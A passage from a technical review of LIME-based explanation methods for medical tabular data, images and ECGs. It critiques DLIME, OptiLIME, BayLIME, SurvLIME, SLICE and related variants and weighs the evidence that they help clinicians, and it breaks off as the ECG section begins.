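The pseudocode in the 2019 paper takes the training data, the new patient and the number of features to show as inputs, but not the classifier. Its last step calculates the distance from the new patient to each member of the cluster and, puzzlingly, fits the regression to predict those distances. Taken literally, the coefficients would describe how other patients differ from this one. They would stay the same if the hospital replaced its neural network with random guesses, and the Jaccard distance between repeated explanations would still be 0.

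The text of the 2019 paper, however, describes DLIME as using the patients together with the classifier's predictions, as LIME does, and the text of the 2021 article repeats this. In *AL-DLIME*, a master's thesis that retested the method, Holm (2023) also describes DLIME as weighting its samples and fitting the surrogate in the same way as LIME. So the distances were probably meant as weights, and the pseudocode left out the predictions. Anyone who programs DLIME from that pseudocode alone will still get perfectly stable explanations, but they will have no connection to the classifier.

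### How local is half of the patients?

With two clusters, each neighbourhood contains half of the training patients on average. The training set for the 569-patient breast cancer data has 455 patients, so the average neighbourhood has about 228. If the regression weights these patients equally, every new patient assigned to the same cluster gets the same coefficients, and the method can produce only two explanations for all patients. Weighting by distance would let explanations differ within a cluster, but only to the extent that the weights favour nearby patients.

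Choosing the cluster by the single nearest patient is also a problem near the border between clusters, where a small change in one laboratory value can change which patient is nearest and therefore the entire reference group. The 2021 article cites a definition of stability in which similar patients should also get similar explanations, but its stability test only repeats the method on the same patient.

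Shankaranarayana and Runje (2019), in *ALIME*, object to using training patients at all. A flexible classifier can partly memorise the diagnoses it was trained on, so its outputs may be much more confident for those patients than for new ones. DLIME would then explain the classifier's behaviour on patients it was trained on, but the clinician wants to know about a new patient.

Small datasets make these problems worse, and Zafar and Khan acknowledge that the number of patients may affect the clusters. The hepatitis training set had 64 patients, about 32 per cluster, which is very few for a regression with around 20 features.

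### The 2021 quality scores

In their 2021 article, Zafar and Khan added a measure of explanation quality, the cosine similarity between an explanation's coefficients and those of a logistic regression, which they treated as the truth. A score of 1 means the two sets are proportional, and 0 means they are unrelated. To see which parts of DLIME mattered, they also tested three variants: one with a different clustering method (k-means), one without clusters that used the 50 nearest patients, and DLIME-Tree, which replaces the linear surrogate with ten regression trees. These are the scores for the five medical datasets.

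| Dataset | DLIME | k-means | 50 nearest | DLIME-Tree | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.564 | 0.564 | 0.564 | 0.299 | 0.512 |
| Hepatitis | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Liver disease | 0.649 | 0.649 | 0.649 | 0.407 | 0.462 |
| Thyroid disease | 0.150 | 0.200 | 0.181 | 0.200 | 0.150 |
| Cardiography | 0.129 | 0.112 | 0.118 | 0.131 | 0.209 |

DLIME scored higher than LIME on three of the five, tied on one and scored lower on cardiography. The article lists only two exceptions to DLIME's lead, both with synthetic data, but LIME's advantage on cardiography was also statistically clear.

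The breast cancer and liver results don't support Zafar and Khan's conclusion that clustering is a necessary step, since three different ways of choosing the neighbourhood scored the same to three decimals. On hepatitis, clusters did beat the 50 nearest patients, but there were only 64 patients to choose from, so those 50 were barely a neighbourhood. The better evidence for clustering comes from synthetic data, where DLIME scored 0.727 against 0.336 for the nearest-patient version on one dataset and 0.890 against 0.301 on another. On a third, k-means scored 0.850 against DLIME's 0.616.

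The measure is a poor test of a local method. A logistic regression uses the same coefficients for every patient, so an explanation that correctly reported something unusual about a neural network's behaviour near one patient would score lower.

The article also compared classification on the breast cancer data using only the features each method selected. Accuracy was 96.49% for DLIME-Tree, 95.61% for DLIME and 94.74% for LIME. With 114 test patients, these figures correspond to 110, 109 and 108 correct classifications, so each method differs from the next by only one patient.

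### An independent retest

Holm compared LIME and DLIME on random forests for breast, ovarian and pancreatic cancer and for heart disease. Holm listed the features each forest relied on most overall (ten in most cases, six for pancreatic cancer) and measured what share of them appeared in explanations with the same number of features. The table gives the score for standardised data first, then for raw data. The chance column shows the average score for a randomly drawn list of features.

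| Dataset | Features shown | Chance | LIME | DLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 10 of 30 | 0.33 | 0.60, 0.80 | 0.27, 0.34 |
| Ovarian cancer | 10 of 44 | 0.23 | 0.70, 0.60 | 0.30, 0.27 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.83, 0.83 | 0.67, 0.67 |
| Heart disease | 10 of 11 | 0.91 | 0.90, 1.00 | 0.90, 0.93 |

LIME did better in seven of the eight comparisons and tied in the other. DLIME scored close to what random lists would score. On pancreatic cancer, DLIME got the lowest possible score, because any two sets of six features chosen from eight share at least four. The heart disease results mean little for either method, since both showed all but one of the features.

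This does not prove that DLIME's explanations are arbitrary, because the list of important features describes the forest as a whole, and a single patient's prediction may depend on others. DLIME may also have chosen closely related features, such as perimeter instead of radius. Its surrogate predicted the diagnoses about as well as the forest did. On the standardised heart disease data, both were right for 87.0% of patients, against 64.7% for LIME's surrogate. DLIME could therefore match the forest's accuracy while naming mostly different features. Jacovi and Goldberg warned that an explanation can match a model's outputs without matching its reasons.

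Holm's own variant, AL-DLIME, drops the clusters. It trains a logistic regression on a small labelled set, uses it to find patients whose predicted probability of disease is between 47% and 53%, and fits the surrogate to them. These patients are close to the border between two diagnoses, but they need not resemble the patient whose prediction is being explained. Holm and Macedo (2023) also published the method as a conference paper, *The Accuracy and Faithfullness of AL-DLIME*. In the thesis, AL-DLIME was as stable as DLIME and identified about as few of the forest's main features on the breast and ovarian data. Holm prepared a questionnaire for doctors, but none took part.

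### OptiLIME: choosing the kernel width

OptiLIME, the 2020 method of Visani and colleagues, keeps LIME's random sampling and searches for the best kernel width. It balances stability against adherence, their term for fidelity as measured by R². In a narrow neighbourhood, almost any smooth curve looks straight, so a linear surrogate fits well. But when the points are close together, moving one changes the line's slope a lot, so the coefficients vary from run to run. In a wide neighbourhood, the coefficients are more stable but the line fits the curve less well.

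They showed this on a toy problem with one feature. They kept 20 points from the curve y = x·sin(x) + 10, fitted a polynomial to them, and treated the polynomial as the classifier. As the kernel width grew, R² fell and stability rose, with some random variation around both trends.

The user of OptiLIME sets a target for R², and the method looks for the largest width that still reaches it. Because stability rises with width, this is also the most stable choice that meets the target. The search maximises a score:

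l = R² if R² is at or below the target, and l = 2 × target − R² if it is above

With a target R² of 0.9, a width that gives an R² of 0.80 scores 0.80, and one that gives 0.95 scores 0.85. Only an R² of exactly 0.9 gets the top score of 0.9. The score penalizes an R² above the target because it gives up stability for a closer fit than the user asked for.

OptiLIME searches for a width using Bayesian optimisation, a method for noisy functions, because each trial requires running LIME and trying every width would take too long. It tries some widths at random, builds a statistical model of how the score depends on width, and uses the model to choose each new width to try. In the medical test, 10 random trials and 30 guided ones took about two minutes per person on a laptop.

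That test used the twenty-year mortality model for the NHANES I health survey, with a target of 0.9. Visani and colleagues showed explanations for two randomly chosen people, a 65-year-old man and a 49-year-old woman. Being male raised his risk score by 3.04 points, while being female lowered hers by 1.49. The model was more strongly curved near the woman, so OptiLIME used a narrower kernel for her, and her explanation was less stable. A doctor who saw the stability indices, which default LIME does not provide, would know to trust her explanation less than his.

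A test on two people is not enough to show that the method works across the whole survey, and it doesn't justify 0.9 as the target R² for a mortality model. OptiLIME also calculates R² on LIME's artificial samples, so a surrogate could reach 0.9 by matching the classifier's predictions for patients who could not exist.

Visani and colleagues also argue that LIME should drop its ridge penalty. The penalty is useful when data are noisy, but a classifier's outputs have no noise because it always gives the same output for the same sample. With a narrow kernel, the penalty also causes the shrinkage that Tan and colleagues later studied in images.

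S-LIME, the 2021 method of Zhou and colleagues, is designed to make explanations more stable by adding samples. At each step of feature selection, it tests statistically whether the leading feature would probably stay ahead of the runner-up in a new run. If not, it draws more samples and tests again. Unlike fixing the seed, this reduces the sampling error, but it requires many more calls to the classifier when two features are nearly tied.

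### ALIME: distance in a compressed space

Shankaranarayana and Runje designed ALIME to improve stability without relying on training patients the way DLIME does. ALIME generates many artificial patients in advance and reuses them for every explanation. It changes how their closeness to the real patient is measured.

ALIME uses an autoencoder, a neural network with two halves. The first half compresses a patient's record into a shorter list of numbers, and the second half reconstructs the record from that list. Shankaranarayana and Runje added a little random noise to each training record and trained the network to recover the original, so it had to learn which values usually go together. ALIME measures the distance between the compressed records of the real patient and each artificial patient. It discards artificial patients that are too far away, weights the rest with an exponential kernel,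 and fits a ridge regression to them.

They tested ALIME with a small neural network on the same kinds of data as DLIME: breast cancer (699 patients), hepatitis (155) and liver disease (583). To measure stability, they ran ALIME and LIME ten times each on one test patient and compared the spread of the coefficients. To measure fidelity, they averaged R² and the surrogate's squared error over all the test patients. ALIME did better than LIME on every measure and all three datasets. They published these results as graphs and called for a more thorough analysis. In the stability test, they drew new artificial patients for each run. A hospital that stored one set would get identical explanations every time, for the same reason as with a fixed seed.

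The autoencoder may not solve the problem of impossible patients either, because it is trained to remove deviations from the usual pattern. If an artificial patient has a normal haemoglobin and an absurd haematocrit, the network may compress the record to nearly the same numbers as a normal one. The absurd record would then count as a close neighbour, even though the classifier still receives the absurd value. Shankaranarayana and Runje did not test for this.

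### gLIME: a graph of related features

Dikopoulou, Moustakidis and Karlsson (2021), in *gLIME*, replaced the list of coefficients with a graph. Their gLIME, with a small g, is unrelated to the GLIME that Tan and colleagues developed for images. It makes 5,000 altered copies of the patient and collects the classifier's outputs, much as LIME does. It then treats the output as one more column in the table and calculates the partial correlation between every pair of columns, which is the linear relationship that remains after allowing for all the others:

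r = −k_ij / √(k_ii × k_jj)

Here k_ij is the entry for columns i and j in the inverse covariance matrix. A technique called the graphical lasso sets the weakest relationships to zero. Each remaining relationship becomes a line in the graph, and the features joined directly to the prediction are the main reasons for it. The method also traces a path from the prediction to its strongest neighbour, then to that feature's strongest neighbour, and so on until the strength of the link falls below 0.1.

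Dikopoulou and colleagues tried this on 699 breast biopsies, each with nine features, and on the records of 3,873 people in a knee osteoarthritis study, each with 40 features. For one biopsy, the prediction of a benign tumour was most strongly linked to bare nuclei (−0.395), clump thickness (−0.304) and bland chromatin (−0.216), so higher values of each counted against "benign". The two most strongly linked features were uniformity of cell size and uniformity of cell shape (0.594).

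They measured stability with Kendall's tau, which equals 1 when two rankings agree completely. Over ten runs on that biopsy, the average was 0.934 for gLIME and 0.819 for LIME. The abstract gives 76–96% for gLIME and 52–77% for LIME across both datasets, but LIME's average of 0.819 falls outside its range. The test covered four cases per dataset.

The links between features are easy to misread because the calculation also holds the prediction constant. Suppose two unrelated findings each raise the predicted risk. Among samples with the same predicted risk, those with more of one finding tend to have less of the other, which creates a negative link between them. If the prediction is the sum of the two findings and an unexplained part, and these three parts have equal variance, the partial correlation between the findings is −0.5. A clinician could mistake this link for a fact about the disease,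 although it comes from the classifier.

### BayLIME: adding prior knowledge

*BayLIME* (2020) replaces LIME's regression with a Bayesian one, which combines the evidence from the samples with an expectation set beforehand, called a prior. For a single feature, the result is a weighted average:

w = (p₀w₀ + p₁w₁) / (p₀ + p₁)

Here w₀ is the expected coefficient and w₁ is the one estimated from the samples. The two values of p are their precisions, which are higher when there is less uncertainty. Suppose two runs of LIME give lactate coefficients of 0.20 and 0.40. With a prior of 0.30 and equal precisions, the results become 0.25 and 0.35, which halves the disagreement. LIME's ordinary ridge penalty works like a prior of zero for every feature.

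*BayLIME* reports more consistent explanations, less sensitivity to the kernel width and better fidelity. Any strong prior, even a wrong one, will produce the first two, because the explanation approaches the prior as p₀ grows, regardless of the classifier's outputs. Fidelity improves only if the prior accurately describes the classifier.

A prior that correctly describes the disease could hide an error in the model. Suppose that LIME's samples give asthma a coefficient of −0.10 in the pneumonia model that had learned to lower the risk for patients with asthma. A chest physician expects asthma to raise the risk and sets a prior of +0.20. With equal precisions, the explanation shows +0.05, which looks sensible but hides the error it should expose. *BayLIME* suggests drawing on other techniques that look inside a model, which would supply knowledge about the classifier, but leaves practical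 ways of obtaining priors to later work.

### SurvLIME: explaining predictions over time

Many clinical models predict when something will happen, such as death or the return of a cancer, and output a curve over time for each patient. Standard LIME can only explain a single number, so in the OptiLIME test Visani and colleagues explained one overall risk score. SurvLIME, which Kovalev, Utkin and Kasimov introduced in 2020, explains the whole curve.

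It uses the Cox model as its surrogate. This model has been standard in medical statistics since the 1970s, so many clinicians already know how to read it. It describes the cumulative hazard H, the total risk that a patient has accumulated by time t:

H(t | x) = H₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b_d x_d)

H₀ is a baseline curve estimated from the training patients, and each b is the coefficient of one feature. SurvLIME makes perturbed samples around the patient, gets the classifier's curve for each, and chooses the coefficients that bring the Cox curves as close as possible to the classifier's. As in LIME, nearer samples count for more. Taking logarithms turns the formula into a sum, so the fit is again a weighted least-squares problem, summed over all the time points. SurvLIME-Inf, by the same three researchers, minimises the largest gap between the curves instead of the sum of squared gaps,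 which makes the fit a linear programme, a simpler kind of optimisation problem.

The exponential of a coefficient is a hazard ratio. If smoking has a coefficient of 0.69, then exp(0.69) is about 2, so near this patient, smoking doubles the classifier's predicted hazard at every moment. A coefficient of 0.05 per year of age multiplies the hazard by 1.05 for one extra year and by 1.65 for ten extra years.

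Survival probability is exp(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard, so doubling the hazard squares the survival probability. If the classifier predicts an 80% chance that a non-smoker survives five years, the surrogate predicts 0.8², or 64%, for an otherwise identical smoker. The risk of death rises from 20% to 36%, which is less than double.

The Cox model also assumes that each ratio stays constant over time. A major operation may raise the risk of death for a month and lower it for years afterwards. A classifier could learn both effects, but SurvLIME has only one coefficient for them. That coefficient might be close to zero, which would make the operation seem irrelevant.

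### Newer variants and the place of medical knowledge

Two later variants were designed for tables in general. *Green LIME* (2025) uses the statistical theory of experimental design to choose informative samples, so LIME needs fewer calls to the classifier. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) replaces the linear surrogate with a tree-shaped neural network.

DLIME, ALIME, gLIME, OptiLIME and S-LIME are general methods, even when tested on medical data, and would work in the same way on loan applications. DLIME and ALIME learn from real patients' data which values tend to occur together, but they have no rules for which combinations are impossible or which thresholds are dangerous. SurvLIME takes its surrogate from medical statistics but would apply equally to machine failures. Only BayLIME lets users enter expert knowledge, and its funding came partly from projects on offshore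 robots and underwater vehicles.

The test data are also much tidier than hospital records. DLIME, ALIME, gLIME and Holm's thesis all used one of two versions of the same Wisconsin breast cancer data, with a single set of measurements per patient. The studies mostly handled missing values by removing patients. Zafar and Khan removed 75 of the 155 people with hepatitis, and Holm removed 137 of the 349 in the ovarian data. In a hospital, most patients lack most tests, and whether a doctor ordered a test can itself predict the outcome.

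Some medical knowledge would be easy to add to ordinary LIME. The software accepts custom ranges, so a hospital could divide potassium at 6.0 mmol/L instead of at the quartiles. It could also treat urea and creatinine as one feature for kidney function, or discard every sample whose pH, carbon dioxide and bicarbonate contradict each other. These changes would affect which samples LIME gives the classifier, whereas a clinical prior in BayLIME changes the explanation calculated from the classifier's predictions.

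## How has LIME been changed for medical images?

LIME's explanation of an image depends largely on how the software divides the image into superpixels and what it puts in place of the superpixels it hides. Unlike a table, an image has no ready-made features, so an algorithm or a person has to draw them.

Five responses to these problems appeared between 2019 and 2024, including SLICE and DSEG-LIME, which were tested mainly on everyday photographs. The 2025 survey by Knab and colleagues lists only one image variant, ExpLIMEable, as specific to healthcare.

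### Superpixels that cut or blur a lesion

The three segmentation algorithms in LIME's image software (quickshift, SLIC and Felzenszwalb's method) group neighbouring pixels of similar colour. This works fairly well in a photograph of a dog on grass, where the colour changes at the edge of the dog. But a tumour on an MRI scan may fade into the tissue around it, and neighbouring organs on an X-ray can have almost the same brightness.

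*LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) shows that in photographs of skin lesions with several colours or a blurred border, some superpixels contained both lesion and healthy skin. LIME gives each superpixel one coefficient, so it marks both the lesion and the healthy skin in that superpixel as evidence, or neither.

Splitting a lesion into several superpixels causes a different problem. Suppose a classifier returns 0.90 for a scan with a tumour and 0.10 once the tumour is completely hidden. If one superpixel covers the tumour exactly, its coefficient is 0.80. The table shows the coefficient of each piece when the algorithm cuts the tumour into equal parts. It assumes that LIME hides each part half the time and weights all copies of the scan equally.

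| Pieces of tumour | Each piece adds an equal share | Any one piece is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.0000015 |

In the last column, hiding a piece changes the output only if all the other pieces are hidden too. With 20 pieces, that happens about once in 500,000 copies, so the map of the tumour is blank even though the classifier depends entirely on the tumour.

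A classifier with the opposite behaviour, whose output falls to 0.10 as soon as any piece is covered, gives exactly the coefficients in the last column. A blank map can therefore mean either that the smallest piece of tumour is enough to keep the output high or that covering any piece lowers it. The average output over all the copies, which the heat map doesn't show, would distinguish the two, since it would be close to 0.90 in the first case and 0.10 in the second.

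### Lymph-node slides

In *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Classification of Lymph Node Metastases*, Palatnik de Sousa, Vellasco and Costa da Silva (2019) found blank maps of this kind on real tissue. They used PatchCamelyon, a public collection of 96-by-96-pixel images from the lymph nodes of patients with breast cancer. An image counts as positive if its central 32-by-32-pixel square contains at least one pixel of tumour. They used LIME to explain two neural networks that other people had trained for a public competition. For each image, they made 10,000 copies with random superpixels covered in black.

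They tuned the three segmentation algorithms to produce the same number of superpixels, usually between 20 and 40, and examined roughly forty images by eye. Where tumour of an even texture filled the whole image, the maps were mostly close to white, including in one case where the network's output for tumour was above 0.98. Felzenszwalb's method was the exception, because it sometimes merged all the similar tissue into one giant superpixel, whose coefficient was often above 0.95. These results fit the last and first rows of the table above. The labels probably contribute too, because one pixel of tumour makes an image positive, so a network that has learned the labels well should need only a small piece of tumour to classify an image as positive.

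Where the tumour covered part of the image, the strongest regions of the map lay inside the area pathologists had outlined. Images that the networks classified as healthy gave nearly blank maps. Palatnik de Sousa and colleagues took this to mean that the networks look for signs of tumour and classify an image as healthy when they find none, much as a pathologist does.

They also proposed squaregrid, a method that needs no segmentation settings. It divides each image into seven grids, ranging from 9 to 576 equal squares, runs LIME on each grid, and adds up the maps. The squares don't follow the shapes of cells, and the smallest ones, 4 pixels wide, received almost no weight. The summed maps still agreed with the other methods on most of the important areas.

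When a map is nearly blank, they suggest that a pathologist narrow the colour scale until a pattern appears, as in their example with limits of ±0.001. This is risky because the coefficients for one image typically differed by 0.0001 to 0.001 between their repeated runs. With limits that narrow, random variation from the sampling could produce strong colours.

*Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (Costa da Silva, 2026) used three networks and 2,847 positive images from the same collection. LIME still gave low weights to uniform tumour, while SHAP and Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, did not. The study excluded nearly blank maps from its comparison with the pathologists' outlines, so those scores don't reflect LIME's most obvious failure.

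Running time was also a problem. A whole slide yields between 10,000 and 50,000 of these small images. Averaging LIME's maps over the three segmentation algorithms took 31.7 seconds per image on a fast graphics processor, or 88 to 440 hours per slide. Squaregrid took 8.3 seconds per image, or 23 to 115 hours per slide. It is surprising that squaregrid was faster, since it uses seven divisions of the image and the averaged version uses three. Grad-CAM++ took only 0.06 seconds per image, or 10 to 50 minutes per slide, but it requires access to the network's internals. Costa da Silva recommends Grad-CAM++ for routine work and squaregrid for teaching, audits and talking to patients.

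LIME can also use features with more medical meaning. According to Costa da Silva, Graziani's group built LIME explanations from outlines of cell nuclei and reported sharper and more stable results. Pathologists assess nuclei when they grade a tumour, so they can check a coefficient for a nucleus more easily than one for a square of the image.

### ExpLIMEable: comparing settings on brain MRI

*ExpLIMEable* (Laguna, Heidenreich and colleagues, 2023) presents a dashboard that shows how LIME's explanation of a brain scan changes with LIME's settings. The classifier being explained labels each MRI image as healthy or as one of three tumour types, with a balanced accuracy of 97.9% on the validation data. Users pick a scan, look through 36 ready-made explanations, and can then add new ones with any of four segmentation algorithms. The dashboard always replaces hidden superpixels with black, so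 users cannot compare different replacements.

Laguna and colleagues' software lets the user change which altered copies LIME learns from. It compresses the copies into a few dimensions, groups them into clusters, and fits the surrogate only to those in the same cluster as the original scan. This could remove the strangest images from the neighbourhood, but Laguna and colleagues do not report measurements of whether it improves the explanations' stability or fidelity.

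Laguna and colleagues describe how an imagined user might explore the tool. With very large superpixels, LIME marks most of the brain as evidence for the tumour, including tissue that looks healthy. The user then tries other ways of dividing the image and notes that LIME seems more stable when one superpixel contains the whole tumour. Laguna and colleagues call this finding tentative. They had prepared only six scans, three with a meningioma (a tumour of the membranes around the brain) and three of healthy brains, and they ran no user study.

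ExpLIMEable's long-term aim is for clinicians to choose settings that give a faithful explanation in line with their own mental model. But a faithful explanation may not match what the clinician expects. A radiologist who looks through 36 explanations and keeps the one that marks the tumour has selected for plausibility. If the classifier depends on something at the edge of the skull, the explanations that reveal this will look wrong, and the radiologist will probably discard them. ExpLIMEable is safer as a tool for developers, who can use it to see how widely the explanations vary before anyone shows one to a clinician.

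### DSEG-LIME: regions from a foundation model

*Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) introduces DSEG-LIME, which segments the image with Segment Anything, a large model trained to outline objects in many kinds of images. After Segment Anything finds every region it can, DSEG-LIME drops regions smaller than 500 pixels and arranges overlapping ones in a tree, so that a car sits above its doors and windscreen. It then assigns leftover pixels to the nearest region and runs LIME on the top level of the tree. If the user wants more detail, the method divides the most important regions into their parts and runs LIME again.

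The main test used 100 ImageNet photographs and the EfficientNetB4 network. Knab and colleagues tuned four older segmentation algorithms to give about as many regions as Segment Anything, 21 on average. They hid the regions each explanation marked and counted how often the network changed its answer. Separately, 87 crowd workers rated explanations of 20 of the photographs from 1 to 5. These are the results with standard LIME.

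| Segmentation | Answers changed, of 100 | Size of explanation | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment Anything | 72 | 0.17 | 4.16 |
| SLIC | 39 | 0.15 | 3.01 |
| Quickshift | 33 | 0.12 | 1.99 |
| Felzenszwalb | 43 | 0.12 | 3.25 |
| Watershed | 44 | 0.12 | 2.59 |

The deletion result is a large improvement, but DSEG-LIME's explanations also covered more of the picture, and hiding more of a picture is more likely to change the network's answer. In the reverse test, which kept only the marked regions, the answer stayed the same for 77 photographs with DSEG-LIME and 79 with watershed. The methods were about equally stable, with an average standard deviation of a coefficient over 16 runs of 0.010 for DSEG-LIME and 0.011 or 0.012 for the others.

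The ratings measure how plausible the explanations look. Knab and colleagues asked the workers to judge by their intuitive understanding and the predicted class, and a neat outline of a dog will look better than a ragged one even if it doesn't match the network more closely.

Knab and colleagues present DSEG-LIME as a method for images that need no specialist knowledge, and they warn that older algorithms may do better where such knowledge matters. Medical images are one such case. The 500-pixel limit would remove nearly every cell nucleus from the lymph-node images, where each pixel is about a micrometre wide and even a large nucleus, 15 micrometres across, covers fewer than 200 pixels. A hospital could lower the limit, but it would first have to check that Segment Anything can find the nuclei.

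### LIMEcraft: regions drawn by the user

LIMEcraft lets the user draw around a lesion or load an existing outline. It then divides the inside and the outside into superpixels separately, so no superpixel crosses the border. The user also sets the number of superpixels in each region. For example, a dermatologist could divide a small mole into ten superpixels and the surrounding skin into five.

Hryniewska and colleagues demonstrated the drawing tool on skin photographs but measured its stability on ten handwritten digits. As they added more noise to the digits, explanations with a hand-drawn outline changed less than LIME's. Part of this difference is automatic, because the outline stayed the same while LIME recomputed its superpixels from the noisy image.

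In a user study, 20 people tried LIME and LIMEcraft on five non-medical photographs. They rated LIMEcraft higher on every question and particularly liked choosing their own superpixels.

Hryniewska and colleagues point out that someone outlining lesions by hand won't mark one they miss. If a doctor outlines one mole but the classifier is responding to another near the edge of the photograph, the second mole may end up in a large superpixel with a lot of normal skin. Drawing also takes a clinician's time for each image, which would be hard to justify in a screening clinic with hundreds of cases a day.

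### What replaces a hidden patch?

The colour that LIME puts over a hidden patch also affects the classifier's output.

Pneumonia usually appears on a chest X-ray as a pale shadow on a dark lung. Suppose a classifier gives a healthy chest a pneumonia score of 0.10, but gives it 0.40 when LIME covers a patch of dark lung with grey, because the grey square resembles a shadow. The patch gets a coefficient of about −0.30, so it is shown as evidence against pneumonia, even though much of that evidence comes from the grey fill.

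Other replacement colours also cause problems. A black square inside a brain matches the empty background of the scan, but it looks like a square hole, which real brains don't have. A solid black area on a stained tissue slide is unlike anything in the training data. Using a superpixel's own average colour changes the image less, but it may hide too little. If an evenly bright tumour fills one superpixel, this replacement hardly alters it. The classifier still receives a bright patch of the same shape, so its output barely changes and the tumour gets a coefficient near zero. Laguna and colleagues also note that replacement affects uniform superpixels differently from those with a varied texture.

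Bora, Terhörst and colleagues, in *SLICE*, replaced the solid colour with a blur in 2024. Their method, SLICE, tries several strengths of blur for each image and keeps the one that gives the surrogate the best fit, measured by an adjusted form of R². It then looks for superpixels whose coefficients change sign. It resamples the altered copies many times, fits a surrogate to each resample, and calculates the sign entropy of every superpixel:

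H = −p₊ log₂ p₊ − p₋ log₂ p₋

Here p₊ and p₋ are the estimated probabilities that the coefficient is positive or negative. The entropy is 0 for a superpixel whose coefficient is always positive, 0.47 for one whose coefficient is positive nine times in ten, and 1 for one whose coefficient is positive and negative equally often. SLICE drops every superpixel with an entropy above 0 and repeats the procedure until the remaining ones are stable.

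The test used 50 photographs of pets, 50 of everyday objects, and two networks, with 20 runs for each combination. SLICE was far more consistent than LIME or BayLIME, and the blur alone produced most of the gain. Some of the remaining gain follows from how consistency was scored, because the score uses the same sign entropy that SLICE uses to drop superpixels.

Fidelity also improved, but by less. Bora and colleagues removed superpixels in order of importance and tracked how quickly the network's output fell. LIME did better than SLICE in only 11 of the 200 combinations of image and network. When they added superpixels back, LIME did better in 48. The median differences in the area under the curve were small, between 0.002 and 0.01. SLICE was also slower, taking 89 seconds per image with one network, compared with 19 for LIME.

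It's uncertain whether any of this would apply to medical scans. SLICE calculates each blurred pixel from a square of only 5 by 5 pixels, and the blur strengths that Bora and colleagues illustrate are mild. A brain tumour 40 pixels wide would still look bright and round. The blur would erase tiny features, such as the specks of calcium that can be an early sign of breast cancer on a mammogram. SLICE's coefficients therefore depend mainly on fine texture, while LIME's depend on everything in the patch. If a classifier recognises tumours by their size and brightness, SLICE could give very stable explanations that omit the tumour.

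SLICE can also drop superpixels that the classifier uses. Sometimes a superpixel's coefficient changes sign because the superpixel counts for the diagnosis when another one is visible and against it when that one is hidden. SLICE would treat this superpixel as unstable and remove it from the explanation.

### Why a marked region is not a finding

A highlighted patch may contain a colour, a border, a texture and a stray hair, and LIME masks them all at once. It can therefore show where the relevant pixels are, but not which of these features affected the prediction.

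LIME could produce the same picture, with the mole highlighted, for a skin classifier that relies on the mole's irregular border and for one that relies on its brown colour. A dermatologist would probably assume that the classifier uses the features he or she would use, and would see nothing in the picture to contradict this.

To investigate what about the outlined area affects the prediction, LIMEcraft users can recolour, enlarge, rotate, move or erase the area and see how the prediction changes. Hryniewska and colleagues tried this on one photograph of an ordinary mole, using a network that classified 64.6% of images correctly across seven types of lesion.

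| Change to the photograph | Most likely class | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary mole | 54.79% |
| Different colour | Benign keratosis | 99.80% |
| Lesion enlarged | Melanoma | 52.86% |

Removing the hair lowered the probability of an ordinary mole to 33.54% and also changed the most likely class from a harmless mole to melanoma, a dangerous cancer. Hryniewska and colleagues say that hair removal did not change the prediction drastically, but the difference would matter to a patient. A LIME picture of the original photograph could not have shown that the prediction depended on the mole's colour, its size and the hair across it.

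These edits have the same weakness as LIME's grey patches, because a recoloured mole may not resemble any mole in the training data. The network was also already unsure about the original mole. The test on one photograph shows that the tool works, but a dermatologist would need to judge which edits are realistic, and someone would have to repeat them on photographs of many patients.

The lymph-node studies have the same gap. Palatnik de Sousa and colleagues noticed that highlighted regions often contained large, irregular nuclei, which pathologists also use to grade tumours. But those regions also tended to be a lighter pink or purple, and LIME can't separate the effect of the nuclei's shape from that of the stain's colour. Costa da Silva found the same kind of nuclei in the highlighted areas with every method, and warns that staining differences between laboratories could change the maps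 even when the tissue is the same.

A map of locations is still useful for finding cases where a classifier relies on the wrong part of an image. The snow that the husky classifier relied on was easy to spot because it was beside the animal, and a hospital's mark in the corner of an X-ray is just as easy to spot. The map is much less helpful when the shortcut is inside the lesion, as with a hair or a surgeon's ink, or when it affects the whole image, as stain colour does.

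### Has anyone measured a benefit to clinicians?

*Local interpretable model-agnostic explanation approach for medical imaging analysis* (Hassan, Abdulkadir and colleagues, 2024) reviews the use of LIME on medical images. According to *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* (Alalawi, 2026), the review covered 52 articles and concluded that LIME helped clinicians interpret models' decisions and raised their confidence in them.

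The strength of that conclusion depends on how many of the 52 articles tested clinicians. Alalawi's summary does not give the number that measured a benefit or the number that only asserted one. Without those numbers, the conclusion is weak evidence, because a claim that many papers repeat in their introductions can look like a finding when a review collects it.

*Multi-Modal Graph Neural Networks for Colposcopy Data Classification and Visualization* (Chatterjee, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists LIME pictures among the outputs of a cervical cancer classifier, "aiding clinician trust and decision support". The abstract reports a validation accuracy of 98.98% but no measurement of trust or of doctors' decisions. It also states that the visual explanations confirmed the model's focus on the relevant parts of the lesion, but this claim is only about where in the image the model focused.

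Of the methods papers, only DSEG-LIME and LIMEcraft included user studies, and both used non-medical photographs. Costa da Silva says that a study with pathologists is needed before anyone claims the methods are ready for use. User studies of LIME on medical images exist elsewhere, including one on capsule endoscopy, in which patients swallow a small camera.

To show that a LIME picture helps, a study would have to measure what clinicians do, for example by comparing how often they reach the right diagnosis with the classifier's prediction alone and with the picture added. Higher confidence is not enough, because a picture could make a radiologist more confident in incorrect predictions as well as correct ones, which would not help the patient.

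## How has LIME been changed for ECGs and other time series?

An ECG (electrocardiogram) is as hard to divide into features as an image, and the order of its points matters too. LIME's software handles tables, texts and images but has no module for signals. Researchers have therefore written their own versions, including B-LIME and Sig-LIME for ECGs and LIMESegment and TS-MULE for time series in general. These differ mainly in how they divide the signal and what they substitute for the parts they change.

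### Waves, intervals and single points

An ECG shows the heart's voltage over time. A normal beat begins with the P wave, a low bump that appears when the upper chambers activate. The lower chambers then produce the QRS complex, a tall, narrow spike whose highest point is the R peak. The T wave follows as the lower chambers recover.

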